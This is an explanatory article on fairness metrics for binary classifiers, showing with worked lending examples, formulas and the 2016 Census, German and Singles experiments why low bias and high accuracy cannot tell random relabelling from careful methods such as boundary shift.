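# Why low bias and high accuracy do not show that a classifier is fair: random relabelling and the measures proposed in response

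## Fair classification and how it is usually scored

Fair classification is the part of machine learning that aims to keep automated yes-or-no decisions from discriminating against groups of people. Such decisions include who gets a loan or a job interview and which defendants are released before trial. A program learns to make them from records of past cases, and if those records reflect the prejudices of the people who kept them, the program learns those prejudices too. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on remedies, the earliest from 2009. Researchers mostly rank these remedies by how large a gap between groups remains and how many mistakes the program makes. In 2016 three computer scientists showed that a remedy based on random choice can do well on both measures.

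### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them from a group that has long faced discrimination. That group is the *protected group*, which a fairness method should shield. The *positive outcome* is the decision people want, in this case a loan.

A *classifier* is a rule that takes what the lender knows about an applicant (income, debts, payment history) and returns "accept" or "reject". Most classifiers first compute a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the applicant's apparent chance of being a good risk, and then accept everyone above a *threshold*, say 0.5. The lender trains the classifier on past applicants, each of whom carries a recorded label, "good risk" or "bad risk". It then tests the classifier on other applicants whose labels it has held back. Suppose the test comes out like this (the figures are invented):

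| | Outside the protected group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded as good risks | 300 | 250 |
| Good risks accepted | 270 | 175 |
| Bad risks accepted | 30 | 25 |
| Accepted in all | 300 | 200 |

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for "accept", $Y=1$ for a recorded good risk, and $A=1$ for membership of the protected group. The *label error* is the share of people whose decision differs from their recorded label:

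$$\text{label error} = \Pr(\hat{Y} \neq Y).$$

The lender wrongly accepts 55 people and wrongly rejects 105, so its label error is 16 percent and its *accuracy*, one minus the error, is 84 percent. Two other rates separate the two kinds of mistake. The *true positive rate*, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)$, is the share of recorded good risks who get a loan, which is 90 percent outside the protected group and 70 percent inside it. The *false positive rate*, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$, is the share of recorded bad risks who get a loan, which is 15 percent outside the group and 10 percent inside it.

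The simplest measure of unfairness ignores the labels and compares acceptance rates. This is the *parity gap*, which much of the literature simply calls *bias*:

$$\text{bias} = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

The lender accepts 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. A gap of zero is called *statistical parity*, or demographic parity.

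Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought this the wrong target. Statistical parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. It also forbids a perfect classifier whenever the groups really do differ in how often they repay. Their alternatives compare people with the same label. *Equal opportunity* asks for equal true positive rates:

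$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

*Equalized odds* also requires this equality among the recorded bad risks, which means that false positive rates must match. The lender in the table fails both tests.

The choice between these criteria has large consequences, as Hardt and colleagues found using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender who breaks even on borrowers with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, and worked out the most profitable thresholds under each rule, with race as the protected attribute. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted had much more trouble getting a loan than non-defaulters of other races. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and statistical parity 69.8 percent, and under statistical parity the disadvantage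 was reversed. Equalized odds also required some random lending decisions, so randomness is not limited to crude methods. One threshold per group could not satisfy equalized odds, so each group got two, and applicants who fell between them received a loan with a fixed probability.

All these criteria use only each person's group, label and decision. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious", because they do not depend on what the features mean or how the classifier uses them, and warn that meeting one does not prove that a classifier is fair.

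### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the recorded labels are correct, but they may not be. *Label bias* means that the labels are wrong in a way that disadvantages a group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give examples from outside banking: heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods biases crime data against black Americans, and patients with poor access to care go undiagnosed, so their files show them as healthy.

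*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) formalizes the idea by treating the recorded label $Y$ as a noisy version of a fair label $Y^*$ that nobody observes. The probabilities $\Pr(Y \mid Y^*, A)$ describe the distortion completely. A common simplification is to assume that labels outside the protected group are correct and that errors inside it only change good labels to bad ones.

Suppose 300 of the lender's 500 protected applicants were in truth good risks, the same number as in the other group, but past loan officers recorded 50 of them as bad. A classifier that matches the records perfectly has a label error of zero and a parity gap of 10 points, and it rejects all 50. A classifier that predicted the true risks would accept them and close the gap, but its label error would be 5 percent. On accuracy alone, the lender would choose the classifier that reproduces the loan officers' errors. Fish, Kun and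 Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, make the general point that with only biased data to test against, "only a biased classifier could achieve perfect accuracy".

Equal opportunity and equalized odds have the same problem, because they use the same records. The classifier that copies the loan officers accepts every recorded good risk and rejects every recorded bad one in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. The parity gap does not use labels, which is the best argument for keeping it despite the objections of Hardt and colleagues. Much of the disagreement over the two families of criteria depends on how far one trusts the labels. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, assumes that they are objectively correct, for instance because the loan either was or was not repaid.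 Fish and colleagues assume that they are not, and that no legitimate factor explains the difference between the groups.

Biased labels can make a classifier less fair and less accurate. Ceccon and colleagues used the Adult dataset, a set of American census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. In the training data, they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, then tested on unaltered records. The difference in true positive rates between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When they instead removed four-fifths of the women from the training data, the difference was 0.09. In a lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy against the true outcomes falls steadily as the bias in the labels grows. A real lender would not see that decline because it would have only the biased labels to check against.

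### Two axes

Like accuracy, the parity gap cannot be the only goal, because a lender who rejects everybody has a gap of zero. Researchers therefore reported both. Fish and colleagues frame the task as finding the classifier that reaches statistical parity with the least error or, more generally, studying how much error rises as bias falls. On a plot of bias against error, each method is a point, or a curve if the user can tune it, and the best methods lie nearest the corner where both are zero. In 2015 Žliobaitė described plotting discrimination against accuracy as the typical way to compare methods.

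This practice has continued. Hort and colleagues found that the publications in their survey used two fairness metrics on average, and that 45 percent used only one. The most common metric was the difference in acceptance rates, which 136 publications used, compared with 91 for equal opportunity. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) still divides its criteria into predictive performance and fairness, but also checks whether a decision changes when only the applicant's protected attribute is changed.

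Such plots can mislead even without random relabelling. Žliobaitė's objection concerned the *selection rate*, the share of all people who receive the positive outcome. About a quarter of the people in the Adult data have high incomes, so a classifier that predicts a high income for nobody has a gap of zero and is still right about three-quarters of the time. Less extreme versions of this happen by accident, because a method that lowers the selection rate can shrink the gap without treating anyone more fairly. *Reranking individuals* (2024) raises the same objection to later benchmark studies.

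A fairness method can also look good merely because it started from a better *base model*, the ordinary classifier to which the method is applied. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, corrected for this in a comparison of 11,000 trained models, measuring unfairness by the violation of equalized odds. Taking the most accurate model and setting a separate threshold for each group matched or beat every other method they tested. Their data were all tables of survey records, so the result may not carry over to images or text.

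### Three places to intervene

Hiding the protected attribute from the classifier, the obvious remedy, rarely helps much, because other features reveal the group. In the Adult data, Ceccon and colleagues used the remaining columns to tell which person was the man in 93 percent of random pairs of a man and a woman. When Žliobaitė withheld gender from a standard classifier on the same data, the parity gap shrank only from 18.3 to 17.6 points.

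A *bias mitigation method* can act on the data (pre-processing), the training (in-processing) or the outputs (post-processing). Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) point out in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that the choice depends partly on access, since someone who has the training data but not the model can still change the data.

"Massaging", a pre-processing method from Kamiran and Calders, ranks past applicants by how creditworthy they look. It then relabels the best-ranked rejected members of the protected group as "good risk" and an equal number of the worst-ranked accepted applicants outside the group as "bad risk". The lender trains the classifier on the altered records. In Žliobaitė's test, this reduced the gap from 17.6 points to 6.9 and accuracy from 84.9 to 83.5 percent.

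In-processing, the most common approach in the survey by Hort and colleagues, changes what the classifier tries to achieve during training. Regularization, for example, adds a penalty for discrimination, so that instead of minimising error alone the program minimises something like

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times |\text{bias}|,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ buys a smaller gap at the price of more mistakes.

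Post-processing adjusts a classifier's decisions without changing the data or the training, as Cruz and Hardt do with separate thresholds for each group. It needs only the scores and each applicant's group, but it openly treats two people with the same score differently according to their group.

### Two ways to close the same gap

The lender accepts 300 people outside the protected group and 200 inside it. To reach statistical parity without taking a loan away from anyone, it must accept 100 of the 300 protected applicants it now rejects, but any 100 of them would satisfy the measure.

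*Boundary shift* lowers the threshold for the protected group alone, from 0.5 to whatever value admits 100 more people, perhaps 0.4. The people added are those who were closest to acceptance. Fish and colleagues, who call this the shifted decision boundary, proposed it as a serious method. They reasoned that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, where its confidence is lowest, so reversing its decisions there should reduce accuracy only slightly.

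*Random relabelling* keeps the same threshold and gives each of the 300 rejected applicants a one-in-three chance of a loan, whether they scored 0.49 or 0.02. On average 100 of them receive loans, so the expected gap is again zero. Fish and colleagues included it as a deliberately naive baseline, which they considered obviously unfair because the relabelling has nothing to do with the task.

Measuring error only partly exposes the weakness of random relabelling. The records mark 75 of the 300 rejected applicants as good risks, so random relabelling accepts about 25 of these along with 75 recorded bad risks, and the lender's label error rises from 16 to 21 percent. If 45 of the 100 applicants nearest the threshold are recorded good risks, boundary shift raises the error only to 17 percent, so it ranks above random relabelling on the same base model. But an elaborate method that closed the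 gap at 22 percent error would rank below random relabelling, as some published methods did in the experiments of Fish and colleagues.

Boundary shift uses what the lender knows about each rejected applicant and random relabelling ignores it, yet both can achieve low bias and high accuracy. Fish and colleagues compare random relabelling to an employer who closes the average pay gap by giving raises to a random group of women. The women whom the employer had underpaid most are no more likely than the others to get a raise.

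## Why two scores cannot show who was relabelled

The accuracy that a lender loses by choosing at random depends on only a few quantities. Let $s$ be the protected group's share of all applicants, $a$ the acceptance rate outside the group and $b$ the lower rate inside it. Random relabelling accepts each rejected member of the group with probability $p$, so on average the group's acceptance rate rises from $b$ to $b + p(1-b)$. Setting this equal to $a$ gives the flip probability:

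$$p = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

Rejected members of the protected group are a share $s(1-b)$ of all applicants, and a fraction $p$ of them are flipped, so the share of applicants whose decision changes is

$$s(1-b)\cdot\frac{a-b}{1-b} = s(a-b).$$

Some of these flips repair a mistake and others make one. Write $q$ for the share of recorded good risks among the people flipped. For them, a wrong rejection becomes a right acceptance. For the remaining $1-q$, a right rejection becomes a wrong acceptance. The label error therefore rises by

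$$s(a-b)\,[(1-q)-q] = s(a-b)(1-2q).$$

The coin enters this formula only through $q$, which for random relabelling is on average the share of recorded good risks among all rejected members of the group. Boundary shift has to close the same gap, so it flips the same number of people. But it picks those with the highest scores and should find a larger share of good risks among them, $q^*$. Subtracting one error from the other leaves

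$$\text{difference in accuracy} = 2s(a-b)(q^*-q).$$

### A worked example

A second invented lender has 1,000 applicants, 300 of them in the protected group. It accepts 40 percent of applicants outside the group and 20 percent of those inside it, with a label error of 15 percent. It therefore rejects 240 protected applicants, of whom 24 are recorded as good risks. The flip probability is $0.20/0.80 = 0.25$. Of the 60 rejected applicants nearest the threshold, 18 are recorded as good risks.

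| | Random relabelling (average) | Boundary shift |
|---|---|---|
| Protected applicants newly accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded good risks among them | 6 | 18 |
| Added label error | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Total label error | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| Parity gap | 0 | 0 |

Random relabelling gives creditworthy applicants whom the lender had wrongly rejected a one-in-four chance of a loan, while boundary shift accepts three-quarters of them. The usual plot of bias against error shows this threefold difference as a 2.4-point difference in accuracy.

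The difference is small because $s(a-b)$ is small. Only 6 percent of applicants are relabelled, so even if random relabelling chose no good risks and boundary shift chose only good risks, their accuracies would differ by at most 12 points. If the protected group were 5 percent of applicants instead of 30, the difference would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.4. A test on 1,000 people measures accuracy with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so comparing results from two papers that used different test samples would not reliably distinguish the methods. The formula also fits the Census results of Fish and colleagues. It implies that random relabelling can add at most 6.5 points of error to their logistic regression, a standard classifier, and the error rose by 6.0.

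A third, carefully designed method might find good risks at a rate of 25 percent, compared with the coin's 10 percent, but start from a weaker base model with the same acceptance rates and an error of 18 percent. Its final error would be $18 + 6 \times (1 - 0.5) = 21$ percent, which is higher than the coin's. In general, a careful method has a higher final error than random relabelling whenever its base model's error is higher by more than $2s(a-b)(q^*-q)$.

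The methods also disagree about more people than you would expect from their scores. Of the 60 applicants whom boundary shift adds, random relabelling accepts 15 on average, and it accepts 45 others instead. The decision depends on which method the lender uses for 90 people, or 9 percent of all applicants. Two runs of random relabelling also disagree about 90 people on average, although their expected scores are identical. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found a similar effect without random relabelling. In its sets of models with nearly equal error, the share of people whose decision flipped was usually well above the error tolerance that defined the set. On a German credit dataset, choosing at random among models within a tolerance of 0.004 flipped the decisions of 6.2 percent of the women.

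One round of coin flips will not close the gap exactly. In the example, the number of new acceptances has a standard deviation of about 7 people, or a little over 2 percentage points of the group's acceptance rate. The variation in the rate shrinks as the number of applicants grows. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, prove that even labels drawn at random satisfy statistical parity with high probability.

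Label bias makes the coin look even better. Suppose past loan officers recorded each protected applicant who was a good risk as a bad risk with probability $\eta$, regardless of the applicant's other traits. The recorded shares $q$ and $q^*$ are then both $1-\eta$ times the true shares, and the measured difference in accuracy shrinks by the same factor. If the officers misrecorded half of the good risks, a measured difference of 2.4 points would mean a true difference of 4.8 points.

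Boundary shift may do no better than random relabelling. It has an advantage only if the score ranks the group's rejected members better than chance, and a lender with few past applicants from the group may not have such a score. Coarse data can also cause problems, because a threshold must accept everyone with a given score or none of them. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) constructs a case with two groups and a single feature with two values. The only deterministic classifiers that reach parity accept everybody or nobody, and both are wrong half the time. A classifier that randomizes some of its decisions also reaches parity and is wrong only three-eighths of the time.

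### Two models with the same table

In the lender example, measuring equal opportunity would show a difference between the methods, because boundary shift accepts twelve more of the good risks. But reporting more statistics of this kind may still not reveal random relabelling, because they are all calculated from the same few counts, and quite different procedures can produce the same counts.

Suppose each of two groups contains 100 recorded good risks and 100 recorded bad risks. One lender uses a fixed rule with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups. Another has a perfect predictor, which knows every applicant's label, but flips each of its decisions with probability 0.3. For both lenders, and in both groups, the expected results are these:

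| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded good risks | 70 | 30 |
| Recorded bad risks | 30 | 70 |

Both lenders have a label error of 30 percent and a parity gap of zero, and both satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. But the fixed rule rejects the same 30 good risks every time, perhaps everyone with a short credit history, whereas the noisy predictor gives every good risk a 70 percent chance of approval. The lenders have the same applicants, so $\Pr(Y, A)$ is the same for both, and $\Pr(\hat{Y} \mid Y, A)$ is also the same. Multiplying the two gives the same joint distribution of decision, label and group, so any criterion computed from that distribution has the same value for both lenders.

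This covers most of the group criteria in use. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, put the table for each group into a single list of eight numbers: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, once per group. They then wrote twelve common definitions of fairness as functions of that list. Nine of the functions are linear and three are quadratic. With $N_0$ and $N_1$ for the sizes of the groups, statistical parity becomes

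$$N_0(TP_1 + FP_1) - N_1(TP_0 + FP_0) = 0,$$

and predictive parity, which asks for the same share of good risks among the people accepted in each group, becomes

$$TP_1 FP_0 - TP_0 FP_1 = 0.$$

Accuracy is a linear function of the same eight numbers. Only four of them can vary independently between classifiers, because the test data fix how many good and bad risks each group contains. Even thirty metrics computed from the eight numbers would therefore depend on only four independent values.

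*Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) notes that IBM's fairness toolkit contained more than 70 metrics in 2022, and warns that developers may pick whichever one makes their system look good. It proposes requiring the whole confusion table to match across groups. This prevents cherry-picking, but the fixed rule and the noisy predictor both meet the requirement.

A proof by Hardt and colleagues contains a more general way to build such pairs. If we know the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of being a good risk, we can replace any classifier's decision about each applicant with its decision about a stranger, drawn at random from the same group and with the same estimate. Given the estimate, an applicant's other features carry no information about the label, so the joint distribution of decision, label and group does not change. Hardt and colleagues used this swap to show that an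 optimal classifier under any of their "oblivious" criteria needs only the estimate and the group. A lender could use the same swap to shuffle loans among applicants in the same group with equal estimated risk, without changing the result of any oblivious criterion.

In their best-known argument about these criteria, Hardt and colleagues describe two worlds in which a score has different causes. In one, the most accurate score adds together two features. The first is something like financial activity, which differs between groups only because repayment does. The second is something like the languages spoken at home, which reveals the group but adds no information about repayment once the group is known. In the other world, the most accurate score is wealth alone, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Scoring people by the languages they speak at home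 looks like profiling, while scoring them by wealth does not obviously look like discrimination. Yet the numbers are chosen so that label, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both worlds. In each, about 88 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other repay, and the scores within each group follow the same mixture of two bell curves. An oblivious test uses only this joint distribution, so it must give the same result in both worlds.

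Adding the features to the test does not help much in that case. Wealth could equal the sum of the other two features, so a dataset could contain all three without showing which world produced it. The fixed rule and the noisy predictor are easier to separate, because they treat different people differently. Anyone who can run a lender's system twice on the same applicants can see whether the decisions change. The usual scores do not show the coin's effect because evaluators do not collect this information. The two worlds of Hardt and colleagues, however, cannot be distinguished without an assumption about causes.

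*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) argues that criteria based on observed distributions cannot settle questions of fairness, and that researchers should instead ask what they are willing to assume about the process that produced the data. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves a related result about disparities that do not come from features exempted as legitimate. It lists six properties that a measure of such disparities should have, and uses two cases with identical observed distributions to prove that no observational measure has all six. However, causal criteria would not distinguish random relabelling from boundary shift. Both use group membership directly, so a test for that influence would flag both.

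Repeating the usual tests on more groups does not help either. The fixed rule rejects 30 good risks in each group, and if they share a trait that the accepted good risks lack, people with that trait have a true positive rate of zero. The noisy predictor has an expected rate of 0.7 in any group defined by traits. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) proves that a deterministic procedure that makes mistakes must treat at least one morally arbitrary group worse than everyone else, so among imperfect procedures only random ones can be fair to all groups. A sufficiently thorough audit of subgroups would therefore favour the noisy predictor. Whether that is a reason to accept lotteries or to reject the audit is a moral question that the statistics cannot settle.

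### How parity can hold while the group loses

Statistical parity was known to have weaknesses before anyone tested random relabelling. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples in which parity holds and the outcome is still plainly unfair to individuals. Some of these can happen without a bad actor, although later writers often cite them as warnings about bad actors.

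In the example called "reduced utility", an employer chooses the wrong people through ignorance alone. Suppose a minority culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of society does the reverse. An employer who wants the most talented people, but knows only the majority's customs, looks for students of economics. It can hire at equal rates from both groups and still choose less talented applicants from the minority. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so a lender that hid the protected attribute from its classifier could make it too.

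In their "self-fulfilling prophecy", a firm deliberately accepts unqualified members of the protected group so that their failures will justify rejecting the group later. The lender in the worked example could do this by giving all 60 extra loans to people recorded as bad risks. Its label error would be 21 percent, which is 1.2 points higher than with random relabelling and the same as with the careful method on the weaker base model. Both methods would have a parity gap of zero, so an evaluator who had only the two scores could not tell sabotage from honest work with a poor classifier.

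Carelessness produces a milder version. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates, and that take less care to invite the best ones. In an appendix they add that a "less malicious vendor" may pick members of the group at random and so build up a bad track record by accident. They described this selection, which is very close to random relabelling, five years before the experiments of Fish and colleagues. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes the same random selection as intentional, but *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) distinguishes carelessness from malice with the phrase "random, careless, or malicious selection". Hardt and colleagues add an even more innocent cause, a shortage of training data from the protected group.

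Under random relabelling, 54 of the 60 new borrowers are recorded bad risks. If the records are right, someone who later reviewed these loans would find that nine in ten had gone badly, and might blame the policy or the group for this bad track record. Under boundary shift, 42 of the 60 new borrowers are recorded bad risks. Careful selection therefore reduces the harm but does not remove it, unless the records understate how many protected applicants were good risks.

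The third example is subset targeting. Parity for a group does not imply parity for the smaller groups within it, and Dwork and colleagues stress that people can exploit this. Suppose an advertiser must treat people with HIV the same as everyone else but wants to avoid those who have AIDS. If one in twenty people with HIV has AIDS, the advertiser can put everyone with AIDS into one category, along with a random twentieth of the people without HIV. People with and without HIV are then equally likely to be in that category, so parity holds. By refusing to do business with anyone in the category, the advertiser excludes everyone with AIDS but only one in twenty people without HIV.

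Subgroups can also be treated unevenly without anyone planning it, and random relabelling handles this better than boundary shift. Suppose the lender's 300 protected applicants consist of two halves, with acceptance rates of 30 and 10 percent. Random relabelling raises these to 47.5 and 32.5 percent on average. In general, it multiplies the expected difference in acceptance rates between subgroups by $1-p$, so on average it never widens the difference. Boundary shift can widen it. If the 60 people nearest the threshold all come from the half with the higher acceptance rate, the rates become 70 and 10 percent, and the other half gains nothing even though the policy has reached exact parity.

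*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) lists the same three criticisms and replies that they apply to parity alone. It argues that maximizing utility subject to parity avoids some of the main ones. If the labels are sound, this reasonably answers the criticism about careless selection, since a lender that minimized its error would normally have no reason to decide at random. It is less useful to an evaluator, who sees one method's error and rarely knows the lowest error that was possible.

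Dwork and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, which compares individuals. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities with which a procedure gives person $x$ each possible outcome, and let $d(x,y)$ be an agreed measure of how much two people differ for the task at hand. They require

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, one of their choices of $D$ is simply the difference between the two people's chances of acceptance. The rule stops a lender from making arbitrary distinctions between similar applicants, and they present it as protection against the self-fulfilling prophecy.

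Random relabelling does surprisingly well by this standard. All 240 rejected applicants in the protected group have the same 25 percent chance of a loan, so no pair among them can violate the rule. The chance does jump from 25 to 100 percent at the old threshold, but boundary shift creates a larger jump at the new threshold, from 0 to 100 percent. Random relabelling also does better in comparisons across groups. A protected applicant whom boundary shift adds is certain of a loan, while someone outside the group with the same score has no chance. Under random relabelling, their chances differ by only 25 percentage points.

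The rule limits how differently a lender may treat similar people but does not require the lender to treat different people differently, so giving everybody the same odds always satisfies it, as Dwork and colleagues point out. In their framework, the lender's reason to select well comes from the loss function, which measures how bad each decision is for the lender. If that loss is label error, tossing a coin instead of using the score again increases it by $2s(a-b)(q^*-q)$.

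## The 2016 experiment with random relabelling

In October 2015, a few months before the experiment appeared, one of its authors observed in a blog post, *One definition of algorithmic fairness statistical parity* (Kun, 2015), that statistical parity does not show whether a method departed from biased labels for the right people. As an example of low bias, Kun gave a deliberately silly rule for census data that predicts a high income only for people from India. The gap between men and women was 0.3 percentage points. Only 0.3 percent of the people in the data came from India, so the rule rejects almost everyone, and it is wrong about roughly 24 percent of those it rejects. That is close to the 23 percent error of a published fairness method in the 2016 comparison, although Kun had guessed that the rule "probably has very low accuracy".

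Fish and colleagues tested this with better classifiers. They trained three standard learning algorithms on three datasets, closed the gap between groups using both naive and sensible methods, and compared the results with those in earlier papers.

### Data and learners

The largest dataset, Census Income, is the Adult data from the earlier sections. It covers 48,842 Americans, a third of them women. About 30.4 percent of the men and 10.9 percent of the women earned more than $50,000, so the labels have a bias of 19.5 points. The German credit data describe 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. The protected group is people under 25, of whom 59 percent were good risks, compared with 72 percent of the others. The Singles data cover 3,653 single people from a marketing survey. The protected group is defined by gender and makes up 48 percent of the dataset. The task is to predict whether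 household income exceeds $25,000, and the bias is 9.8 points.

A classifier that makes the same decision for everybody has no gap, so its error is a useful baseline. Rejecting everybody gives an error of 23.9 percent on Census and 34 percent on Singles, and accepting everybody gives an error of 30.1 percent on the German data.

Each of the three learners produces a confidence as well as a decision. AdaBoost takes a weighted vote among many crude rules, and its confidence is the margin of the vote. Fish and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds with "decision stumps", rules that each test a single feature of a person. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that separates the two labels with the widest gap, and its confidence is a person's distance from that boundary. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Fish and colleagues split each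 dataset at random into parts for training, model selection and testing, and reported averages over ten runs.

### The methods compared

The first naive method was random relabelling, and its sensible counterpart was the boundary shift. If $c(x)$ is the learner's confidence, between $-1$ (certain rejection) and $1$ (certain acceptance), the shifted classifier accepts

$$c(x) \ge -\lambda \ \text{ in the protected group}, \qquad c(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ outside it}.$$

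The algorithm looks for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest error among those that bring the bias within a chosen tolerance. Because the search happens after training, a user can try many values of $\lambda$ without retraining and see how much the error rises with each reduction in bias.

The case for the method rests on the theory of margins. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a positive label and $-1$ for a negative one. The margin $y\,c(x)$ is then positive when the classifier is right, and large when it is right and confident. An older theorem by Schapire and colleagues says that for a weighted vote, with high probability and for any $\theta > 0$,

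$$\Pr(y\,c(x) \le 0) \le \Pr\nolimits_{\text{train}}(y\,c(x) \le \theta) + \text{err}.$$

The left side is the error on new people. The first term on the right is the share of training examples that the classifier got wrong or got right only narrowly, and $\text{err}$ shrinks as the training sample grows. Fish and colleagues extended this to the boundary shift. Let $F$ be the protected people in the sample with confidence between $-\lambda$ and $-\theta$, whom the shift accepts although the classifier was fairly sure about rejecting them. The error of the shifted classifier is then at most

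$$\Pr(F)\,\Pr(y\,c \ge -\theta \mid F) + \Pr(\text{not } F)\,\Pr(y\,c \le \theta \mid \text{not } F) + \text{err}',$$

where all the probabilities refer to the training sample and $\text{err}'$ is the larger of the sampling terms for the two parts. The first term counts people whom the classifier had rejected confidently and correctly, and whom the shift now accepts. A shift smaller than $\theta$ reaches nobody in $F$, so the guarantee is about as good as before. A larger shift weakens it in proportion to the number of confident rejections it overturns. The theorem covers AdaBoost but not the other two learners. A histogram of AdaBoost's confidences on the Census data fits the theory, since the mistakes cluster around zero.

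The second naive method, *random massaging*, changes training labels at random. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a ranked massaging that, on the full Census data, would change about 2,100 women's labels to high-income and as many men's labels to low-income. Random massaging skips the ranking and leaves the men's labels alone. It gives each woman with a low-income label a 22 percent chance of a high-income label, which changes about 3,150 women's labels, and then trains a classifier on the result.

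This is less naive than it sounds. Suppose a woman's chance of a high-income label was $\pi$ before the flips. Afterwards it is $\pi + p(1-\pi)$, where $p$ is the flip probability. A classifier that learned these new chances perfectly and accepted everyone above one half would accept women with

$$\pi > \frac{0.5-p}{1-p},$$

which for $p = 0.22$ is about 0.36. The noise in the labels averages out during training, and what remains is a lower threshold for women. Random massaging is therefore closer to a boundary shift than to random relabelling, provided that the learner can tell who is a woman. Nothing guarantees that this threshold is low enough to close the gap.

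*Fair weak learning*, the last of Fish and colleagues' own methods, builds fairness into AdaBoost's crude rules. At each round the learner picks the stump with the smallest sum of error and bias. The rest of the boosting procedure is unchanged. Bias fell, but only to 6.8 points on Census and 4.6 on Singles, and they found the trade-off hard to control. Boosting relies on each crude rule being somewhat better than a guess. According to the abstract of *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, a later paper on a related design, training the rules on a reweighted, "fair" version of the data reduces that advantage.

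### Results on the Census data

Each cell of this table gives the label error in percent, followed by the bias in percentage points. Fish and colleagues reported every bias without its sign, so the figures do not show which group had the advantage.

| | Unmodified | Random relabelling | Random massaging | Boundary shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, SVM | 14.7 / 16.9 | 20.1 / 0.5 | 17.4 / 8.0 | 18.7 / 0.4 |
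| Census, logistic regression | 14.8 / 19.7 | 20.8 / 0.4 | 18.1 / 2.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 |
| Census, AdaBoost | 15.3 / 18.6 | 20.8 / 0.9 | 18.6 / 3.8 | 18.2 / 0.1 |
| German, SVM | 28.2 / 8.9 | 27.8 / 7.3 | 30.0 / 4.5 | 29.8 / 2.7 |
| German, logistic regression | 25.4 / 13.8 | 26.6 / 1.0 | 26.3 / 2.0 | 26.9 / 1.4 |
| German, AdaBoost | 26.0 / 26.2 | 24.3 / 3.8 | 26.4 / 3.9 | 27.5 / 0.3 |
| Singles, SVM | 27.2 / 5.5 | 27.9 / 14.6 | 28.8 / 2.6 | 27.2 / 1.1 |
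| Singles, logistic regression | 27.4 / 14.7 | 31.3 / 30.3 | 29.7 / 7.3 | 27.5 / 0.3 |
| Singles, AdaBoost | 26.9 / 9.7 | 30.9 / 21.2 | 28.6 / 1.8 | 29.9 / 1.4 |

On the Census data, random relabelling removed nearly all the bias from each learner, as designed, and raised error by between 5 and 6 points. The boundary shift removed as much bias but raised error by between 3 and 4 points. With the same base model, the usual two scores, bias and accuracy, therefore ranked the boundary shift, the sensible method, first.

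More surprisingly, the SVM with random relabelling was almost 3 points more accurate than the method in *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), with practically the same bias. That method describes each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes. It chooses the prototypes so that both groups resemble each of them equally on average, while keeping as much other information as possible. Fish and colleagues list it at 23.0 percent error and 0.2 points of bias, compared with 20.1 percent error and 0.5 points of bias for the SVM with random relabelling.

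However, Fish and colleagues could not get access to the earlier programs, so they copied the figures from the papers. Their error and the one from Zemel and colleagues may not measure the same thing. Zemel and colleagues' formula bases accuracy on the average distance between the label and the predicted probability, without rounding the prediction to yes or no. If ten people each have a predicted probability of 0.8 and eight of them have positive labels, rounding gives two mistakes, an error of 20 percent, but the average distance is 32 percent. Zemel and colleagues also used a slightly smaller version of the data, with 45,222 records.

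Fish and colleagues mention that three other methods in the 2013 paper all had errors above 20 percent on the Census data. One of these was plain logistic regression with no fairness constraint, yet their own logistic regression had an error of 14.8 percent. This gap of more than 5 percentage points between two versions of the same standard learner is larger than random relabelling's whole advantage. The figures therefore do not establish that random relabelling was more accurate than Learning Fair Representations, although the method's later record, covered in a later section, also bears on the question.

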